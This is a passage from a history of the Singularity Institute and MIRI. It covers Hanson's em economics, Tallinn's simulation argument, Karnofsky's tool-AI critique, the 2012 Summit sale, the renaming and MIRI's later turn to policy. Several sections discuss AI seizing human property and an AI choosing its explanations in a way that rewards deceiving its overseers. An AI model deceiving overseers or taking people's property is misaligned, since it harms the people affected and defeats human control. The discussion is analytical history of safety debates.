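- The transition is over and society has settled down.

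Hanson distinguished the effects of ems from the effects of robots in general. By "robot" he meant a machine that factories can make and that can replace people in most of their work. Factories can make machines quickly, but workers take decades to raise and train, and giving one person 1,000 machines instead of 500 doesn't add much output. If factories can make the workers too, that limit disappears, because someone can train one robot and copy it a million times. Hanson thought the economy might then double every month or week, instead of every 15 years. With monthly doubling, it would be 4,096 times larger after a year.

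Human wages would fall at the same time to the cost of renting a machine that does the same job, because no employer would pay a person more. That would soon be too little to live on. Hanson thought only "very draconian intervention globally" could prevent this. An audience member asked how wages could collapse in a booming economy. Hanson replied that the number of workers would grow much faster than each one's wage fell.

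His other predictions depend on ems specifically. Employers would scan the most able and hard-working people, so trillions of ems might be copies of only about 300 humans. Most would do office work in a comfortable virtual reality. A plumber could start each day by splitting into 1,000 copies, each of which does a two-hour job. All but one of the copies then end, and the remaining one takes the rest of the day off. He remembers a life of leisure, although he and his copies spend nearly all their hours working.

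Ems could also run at different speeds, at a cost roughly proportional to the speed. In a firm where every boss has four subordinates, one em running 21 times faster could replace the top 21 managers and would no longer need to hold meetings with himself. But a fast em notices delays that a slow one doesn't, which limits how far away its colleagues can be. Hanson gave only the resulting distances, but they fit a simple calculation. He put people's fastest reaction time at about a tenth of a second. Suppose an em notices a delay when a signal takes longer than that, in the em's own time, to go out and come back. If $c$ is the speed of light and the em runs $s$ times faster than a human, the greatest distance is

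$$d = \frac{c \times 0.1\ \text{seconds}}{2s} \approx \frac{15{,}000\ \text{km}}{s}.$$

| Speed compared with a human | Time in which the em lives a year | Greatest distance for a meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 16 times | about 23 days | about 1,000 km |
| 256 times | about 34 hours | about 60 km |
| 16 million times | about 2 seconds | about 1 metre |

Ems would therefore crowd into a few large cities, with the fastest in the middle on the most expensive land. Fast ems would tend to be the bosses and the upper class.

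### Humans as retirees

Hanson hoped ordinary humans would live on their investments. If shares kept pace with an economy that doubled every month, $1,000 would become about $1 million in ten months. People with no savings would depend on charity or on taxes paid by everyone else.

He also responded to the fear that machines would kill humans and take their property. Retired people today produce little and own a lot, but people don't kill them to take it. One reason is that attacking their property would threaten the laws and institutions that everyone else depends on. Humans might be safe for the same reason.

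The economist Bryan Caplan attacked this argument in a review on Econlib in 2016, after Hanson had turned the subject into a book, *The Age of Em*. Ems would live through millennia in one human year. Caplan supposed that each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property. His result of about 40 per cent a year implies roughly 100 generations:

$$1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 0.39$$

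The 0.5 per cent figure is invented, and the calculation assumes the same risk in every generation, whereas a custom that had survived 50 generations would probably be safer than a new one. But even a tenth of that risk per generation would add up to about 5 per cent a year, which few people would accept. Caplan's objection shows that being "as safe as retirees" is not very safe when so many generations pass in a year.

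Caplan also thought monthly doubling was absurd because planning laws and shortages of natural resources would slow everything down. Hanson had answered a similar question at the Summit by saying that if society can't cope with rapid change, growth will be slower. His answer is reasonable, but it makes monthly doubling more of an upper limit on growth than a forecast.

Engineers have since built capable AI by training neural networks, mostly on text, rather than by scanning brains, so Hanson's predictions about clans of copied humans, the plumber and the 300 originals no longer have a basis. His predictions about robots in general still do, because companies train a model once and run many copies of it, as he described. These copies can't yet replace people in most physical work, so his claims about wages and growth are still untested.

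The change from ems to AIs trained on text weakens the argument about retirees. An em would remember being human and might have human friends and relatives, but these AIs have no such past. Only the shared dependence on law and property is left to protect people.

Vinge had expected something like this. He said perfect brain scans would require breakthroughs unlike anything in sight, but that AGI would soon produce a substitute. Somebody could give an AGI enough details of a person's life to make it believe it was that person's upload, and it could probably convince many others too.

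### Tallinn on being alive at the right time

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a major supporter of the institute, asked why we happen to be alive just before the most important event in the history of the universe. He took the principle for his answer from Anna Salamon. If you win a lottery at odds of one in ten, be glad. If the odds were one in $10^{60}$, assume that you have misunderstood the rules. Tallinn (2012), in *Why Now?*, told the story through a cartoon programmer called Fred, who learns on television that his job may decide the fate of the universe. The argument went as follows:

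1. People should expect their experiences to be common ones. Drivers usually find themselves in the slow lane because that is where most of the cars are.
2. A mind is an algorithm that a brain happens to run. An exact copy on other hardware would feel the same, and someone who existed in two identical rooms couldn't tell.
3. The universe is probably vast enough to contain many copies of each of us, so what matters is how often an experience occurs across all of it.
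4. Simulated experiences count too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that either humanity dies out before it can simulate its own history, or advanced civilisations hardly ever run such simulations, or we are almost certainly in one. Tallinn found the first two unlikely.
5. Superintelligences would want company, but travel between them is slow or impossible. They could instead simulate other possible superintelligences and talk to those.
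6. To find good ones, they would search through many possible histories. Histories with a shared past need that part only once, so the search is like a tree that keeps branching.

The argument depends mostly on its last step. If each history splits in two at every stage, one beginning leads to 1,024 versions after ten stages. Most of the simulated moments therefore come late, shortly before a superintelligence appears. Living in the twenty-first century would be among the most common experiences, and Fred would have no reason to be surprised.

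Tallinn himself pointed out that in an infinite universe every kind of experience occurs infinitely often, so it isn't clear that any is more common than another. He replied that we lose lotteries more often than we win them, so frequency must count somehow. The motive in the fifth step is a bigger weakness, because if superintelligences don't look for company in this way, the argument gives no reason to expect many simulated centuries. The lottery principle could equally lead Fred to doubt the professor on television and conclude that perhaps no such singularity is coming, which would leave nothing to explain.

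Tallinn presented this as a hypothesis and didn't want anyone to behave differently because of it. He argued that actions inside a simulation still matter, because whoever runs it presumably cares about the result. He added that some of our copies are in the real universe and will do whatever we do.

### Vinge's four paths

Vinge thought the strangeness of Hanson's and Tallinn's talks supported his old claim that a world after the singularity would be unintelligible to us. His own talk was about how the singularity might begin. He said he could see five routes to greater-than-human intelligence and described four of them.

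The first was classical AI, including Kurzweil's project, which he thought was going well. In the second, computers would extend a person's mind. Their answers would have to arrive as quickly and easily as a memory, so that someone who knew little about cinema could talk like an expert. The roboticist Hans Moravec had told Vinge in 1982 that a person who improved along with the hardware would always be able to understand the change, and added, "I intend to ride that curve."

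Vinge called the third path "digital Gaia". It would consist of all the small processors in everyday objects, each able to identify and locate itself and communicate with those nearby. The fourth was the internet with its databases, programs and hundreds of millions of people. He had once looked down on crowdsourcing but had changed his mind. Volunteers had sorted one large data set in 100 hours, when the organisers had expected it to take a year. A few players of a protein-folding game had been better at it than trained biologists.

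Vinge hoped the combination of people and the internet would come first, and thought there was a good chance it would. In the history of life, first movers have often done terrible things to their competitors, but this one would be "profoundly human" and would want to keep its machines, because people can't resist tinkering with them. It could then guide the other three paths safely. When someone asked how a crowd would do that, he said only that it could consider more dangers and more remedies than any small group.

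Classical AI has moved fastest since then. Internet users contributed by writing much of the text from which language models learned, but most of them did not know this and had no say in what the companies built. Being part of the first mover gave them little of the control Vinge had hoped for.

Digital Gaia scared Vinge most, more than AI itself. People rely on objects behaving predictably, as when a dropped pen falls or a door stays where it is. Vinge feared that if every object could sense, communicate and act, and other people could manipulate the network for their own ends, the physical world would become about as stable as the financial markets. He said he had no opinion on how to cure the financial markets, and even less idea what to do about digital Gaia. Connected devices have since become common, but they have not made the physical world unstable in this way.

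## The sale of the Summit, the new name and the turn to research

Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, published the year's most detailed criticism of the Singularity Institute on 11 May 2012. It appeared on Less Wrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky had started in 2009.

### Karnofsky's criticism

People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the institute. Karnofsky (2012) thought that reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising cause, but that withholding money from the institute would probably serve that cause better than donating.

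Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that the institute had built an AI with what it believed were good goals, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent people had checked the institute's argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, because the programmers might have misstated what they valued, the AI might have a false picture of the world, and nobody would have tested the theory by experiment first.

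Karnofsky thought "tool" AI was much safer than "agent" AI. A tool such as Google Maps works out the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent does the same calculation but then carries out the result itself. He argued that nearly all software could run as a tool, and that the institute had assumed AGI would be an agent. He also thought it over 90 per cent likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would not matter, partly because specialised AI might transform the world long before AGI arrived.

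Yudkowsky replied that displaying a plan doesn't make it safe. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, people may be unable to check whether it will work. Programmers could demand explanations that people understand, but the AI would then choose what to say by its effect on them, and a slightly wrong measure of a good effect could reward deception. He also denied that most software gives advice, since a trading program, for example, places orders without asking anyone. Muehlhauser added that even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could build an agent.

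A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, knew this progression from work. Administrators first use a script to answer a question, then let it act by itself once it answers reliably. AI companies have done much the same with language models, which they first sold as chatbots and then turned into agents. Very capable AI could start out as a tool, as Karnofsky argued, but the commenter was right that people wouldn't leave it as one.

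Karnofsky's complaints about the organisation were harder to answer. The institute had lost 22 per cent of its 2009 budget in the theft that Amy Willey Labenz uncovered. Its staff seemed to think they were unusually rational, but they had few outside achievements to support this. They also spent most of their time on blog posts, rationality training and other work that did little to advance the theory of Friendly AI.

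Muehlhauser read a draft and largely agreed about past management. He wrote in the comments that when he became executive director and phoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. On the blog posts and training, he replied that a Friendly AI team would need a few million dollars a year and exceptional mathematicians, and that the institute had to build a movement to find either.

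### CFAR becomes independent

The institute was already handing over its rationality training to a new organization, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), whose name it announced on 8 May, three days before Karnofsky's post. In MIRI's *August 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser asked donors to help finish launching CFAR and to pay for a larger research team.

CFAR ran five workshops in 2012, including one for entrepreneurs and one for mathematically gifted young people. It also released an early version of a phone app called The Credence Game. By January 2013 CFAR was a separate charity that raised all its own money, and Anna Salamon had left the institute to run it.

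### The November workshop

Four weeks after the Summit, before the Singularity Institute had announced any sale, four people met at its Berkeley headquarters to work on one problem in Friendly AI. According to MIRI (2013), they were Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google, and they met from 11 to 18 November. The institute mainly wanted to learn how big such a team should be and whether the problem was tractable. It had thought a significant result unlikely within a week, but the participants thought they had enough material for one to three papers.

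They published the result in 2013 as *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. It starts from a theorem, proved by the logician Alfred Tarski in the 1930s, that a formal language rich enough for arithmetic can't define its own truth. Such a language can refer to its own sentences by numbering them. If it also had a word for "true" that applied to exactly the true sentences, it would contain a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it were false.

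Christiano and his colleagues replaced "true" with a probability $P$ for every sentence. Ideally a system would know its own probabilities exactly, so that if $P(\varphi) = 0.7$, it would be certain that $P(\varphi) = 0.7$. But this fails for a sentence $G$ that is equivalent to "$P(G) < 1$":

- If $P(G) = 1$, the system is certain that $P(G) = 1$. It is therefore certain that $G$ is false, which makes $P(G) = 0$.
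- If $P(G) < 1$, the system is certain that $P(G) < 1$. It is therefore certain of $G$, which makes $P(G) = 1$.

The solution was to ask for slightly less. Whenever a probability lies strictly between two fractions $a$ and $b$, the system must be certain that it lies between them:

$$a < P(\varphi) < b \;\Rightarrow\; P\big(\text{“}a < P(\varphi) < b\text{”}\big) = 1$$

Now $P(G) = 1$ causes no contradiction. The system assigns probability 1 to the claim that $P(G)$ is less than 1 but greater than every ordinary fraction below 1, such as 0.99 or 0.999. This claim is false, but the error is too small for any measurement to detect.

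To prove that such a $P$ exists, the paper starts with an arbitrary assignment of probabilities and considers all the assignments that describe it correctly in this sense. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that at least one assignment correctly describes itself.

The institute cared about this because it expected advanced AI to rewrite its own code. Before a program replaces itself, it has to judge whether it can trust the new version's conclusions. If the new version reasons as the old one does, the program is in effect judging its own reasoning, which is where paradoxes like Tarski's arise. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), a transcript of an October 2013 meeting, records Yudkowsky's view that any such change could be a critical failure, because one error might permanently alter the system's goals.

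The theorem is far from enough to build a safe self-modifying AI. It proves that a suitable $P$ exists, but no computer program can calculate it. The system also can't assign probability 1 to the general rule about intervals, even though it satisfies the rule. And a program that has accurate probabilities for statements about its own probabilities may still have terrible goals, or no good way to choose between actions.

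### The sale

Singularity University (2012) announced on 6 December that it had bought the Summit. It also acquired the Singularity Institute brand and the web address singularity.org, so the institute needed a new name. The two organisations were to produce the Summit together "in some succeeding years".

Ray Kurzweil, who had helped found the Summit, was also co-founder and chancellor of Singularity University. The university bought the Summit to gain more teaching material and a larger international network. It planned to expand the event and organise it around the university's eight tracks of study, only one of which was AI and robotics. Muehlhauser's reasons for selling were that the word "singularity" had acquired broader meanings since 2000 and that the institute could use the money for technical research. He wanted to hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists.

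MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012), a fundraising appeal from the same day, described the sale as the end of 12 years spent mostly building a movement. The institute now considered that work "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". Donors, including Bárász from the November workshop, had promised to match up to $115,000 in gifts.

Neither side announced the price. MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) called it "a sizable chunk of funding" and said that most of it would go into a special fund for Friendly AI researchers rather than daily costs. Muehlhauser compared the deal to a successful exit for a start-up and gave much of the credit to Michael Vassar, the institute's former president, for making the Summit valuable enough to sell. Singularity University first approached the institute in late 2011, months before Karnofsky's post, so the sale can't have begun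 as a response to it.

Joshua Fox, a research associate of the institute, welcomed the sale because the Summit had always been "more SU-like than SI-like". The 2012 programme, which had few talks on the dangers of AI, supports his view. But the conference also won people over to the institute's concerns. According to Timelines, it played "a key causal role" in interesting the physicist Max Tegmark, a speaker in 2011, and in the creation of the Future of Life Institute, which held an influential conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in 2015.

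### From Singularity Institute to MIRI

On 30 January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the announcement, MIRI said it had agreed to the change to avoid confusion with Singularity University. One supporter reported that almost everyone who didn't know both organisations well mixed them up, including nearly every journalist. Another said that people in the pub who knew the word "singularity" replied "ah, Kurzweil!" when he mentioned the Singularity Institute.

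The institute had done some market research before choosing a name. Researchers said they might feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded narrow or "partisan". They also recommended a very general name, like that of the Santa Fe Institute, because an organisation's work can change. The name MIRI chose was general enough that it did not need another when its work later changed twice.

Most supporters who commented on Less Wrong approved of the new name, often because they thought "singularity" sounded unscientific or had lost its meaning. A few missed the old name, and someone suggested "Volcano Lair Doom Institute". Another looked up "Miri" and found a *Star Trek* episode about a planet where only children have survived a catastrophe and must be persuaded that it threatens them too. The institute had seen the episode in search results but had not read its plot.

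The announcement said that the mission was unchanged, but the mission stated in the tax filings changed that year from developing the theory of safe self-improving AI to ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact". The new version still allowed MIRI to build such an intelligence itself "as necessary".

### The Summit after the sale

The planned joint Summits don't seem to have happened. MIRI's archive page still describes the Summit as an annual conference that the institute produces with Singularity University, but the list of talks ends with 2012. Timelines records that Singularity University did not continue the conference in its old form. Amy Willey Labenz, the Summit's producer, left when the institute sold it. She later organised some of the EA Global conferences for the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.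 Timelines describes those conferences as the Summit's partial successor.

Singularity University was running singularity.org by August 2013. It later held its own events in several countries under names such as SingularityU Summit. The encyclopedia entry *Singularity Group* describes the business as an American company that sells executive courses and consultancy and runs a business incubator. The company is not an accredited university. In 2018 it faced allegations of sexual harassment, discrimination and embezzlement.

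### MIRI's research years

MIRI held five more workshops on logic, probability and reflection in 2013. In October Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser defended the new strategy to Karnofsky and two AI researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (later a co-founder of Anthropic). Muehlhauser hoped that mathematics would attract cleverer people than strategy research did and earn more respect from universities. Steinhardt doubted that mathematicians had the best skills for the work, or that AI researchers generally saw a system's reasoning about itself as an important problem.

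They disagreed most about when to make an AI safe. Yudkowsky thought developers had to plan for safety from the beginning. He was fairly comfortable with putting a learned vision system into a Friendly AI, but he didn't think anyone could make a complete AI Friendly after building it without such planning. Steinhardt thought that with enough technical research, developers could add safety later. He also put more faith in statistical testing. Yudkowsky answered that a system could pass 10,000 simulated tests and still fail in the real world, because the real world isn't one more test of the same kind.

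Muehlhauser said at the same meeting that the quickest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". He was right about machine learning. The leading companies trained large networks first and then tried to correct their behaviour, so MIRI's theorems had no obvious use in what they built. Yudkowsky's warning about tests also applies to these systems, and more research on his kind of mathematics wouldn't by itself have solved the problem.

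The mathematics improved in 2016, when MIRI published "Logical Induction", a paper describing a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. A computer can calculate these probabilities, unlike the $P$ of the 2012 workshop, though far too slowly for practical use. The method also gives a system increasingly accurate beliefs about its own beliefs.

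"Logical Induction" helped to win over Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell. Karnofsky went on to lead it, and Muehlhauser left MIRI to work there in 2015. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about its research. A machine-learning researcher then reviewed the paper very favourably, and a grant of $3.75 million followed in 2017. Two more grants by 2020 brought the total to about $14 million, including some money from another donor.

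Nate Soares, a Google employee who had attended the sixth workshop, replaced Muehlhauser as executive director. In 2018 he announced that MIRI would keep most of its new research secret by default. Its winter fundraisers brought in about $2.5 million in 2017, $950,000 in 2018 and $600,000 in 2019. MIRI thought secrecy might be one reason for the decline, since donors could no longer judge the work, and it also blamed lower cryptocurrency prices and changes in tax law. In December 2020 Malo Bourgon, then chief operating officer, reported slow progress on the research directions begun in 2017 and said that MIRI needed to change course.

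### Back to the public

In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders no longer expected anyone to learn how to make a superintelligence safe before companies built one, so they wanted governments to stop the companies. The team working on the mathematical foundations left later that year. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that calls for an international ban on developing superintelligence.

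MIRI was doing public outreach again, 11 years after giving it up to work on mathematics. This time its message was much narrower than the Summit's, and it did not plan to build a Friendly AI itself.

MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), the tax return for 2024, still gives its mission in the words adopted in 2013. In 2024 MIRI took in $1.5 million and spent $6.5 million. According to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, it had assets of $16.5 million and liabilities of $1.25 million. If it kept losing about $5 million a year, the remaining $15.2 million would last until about the end of 2027.
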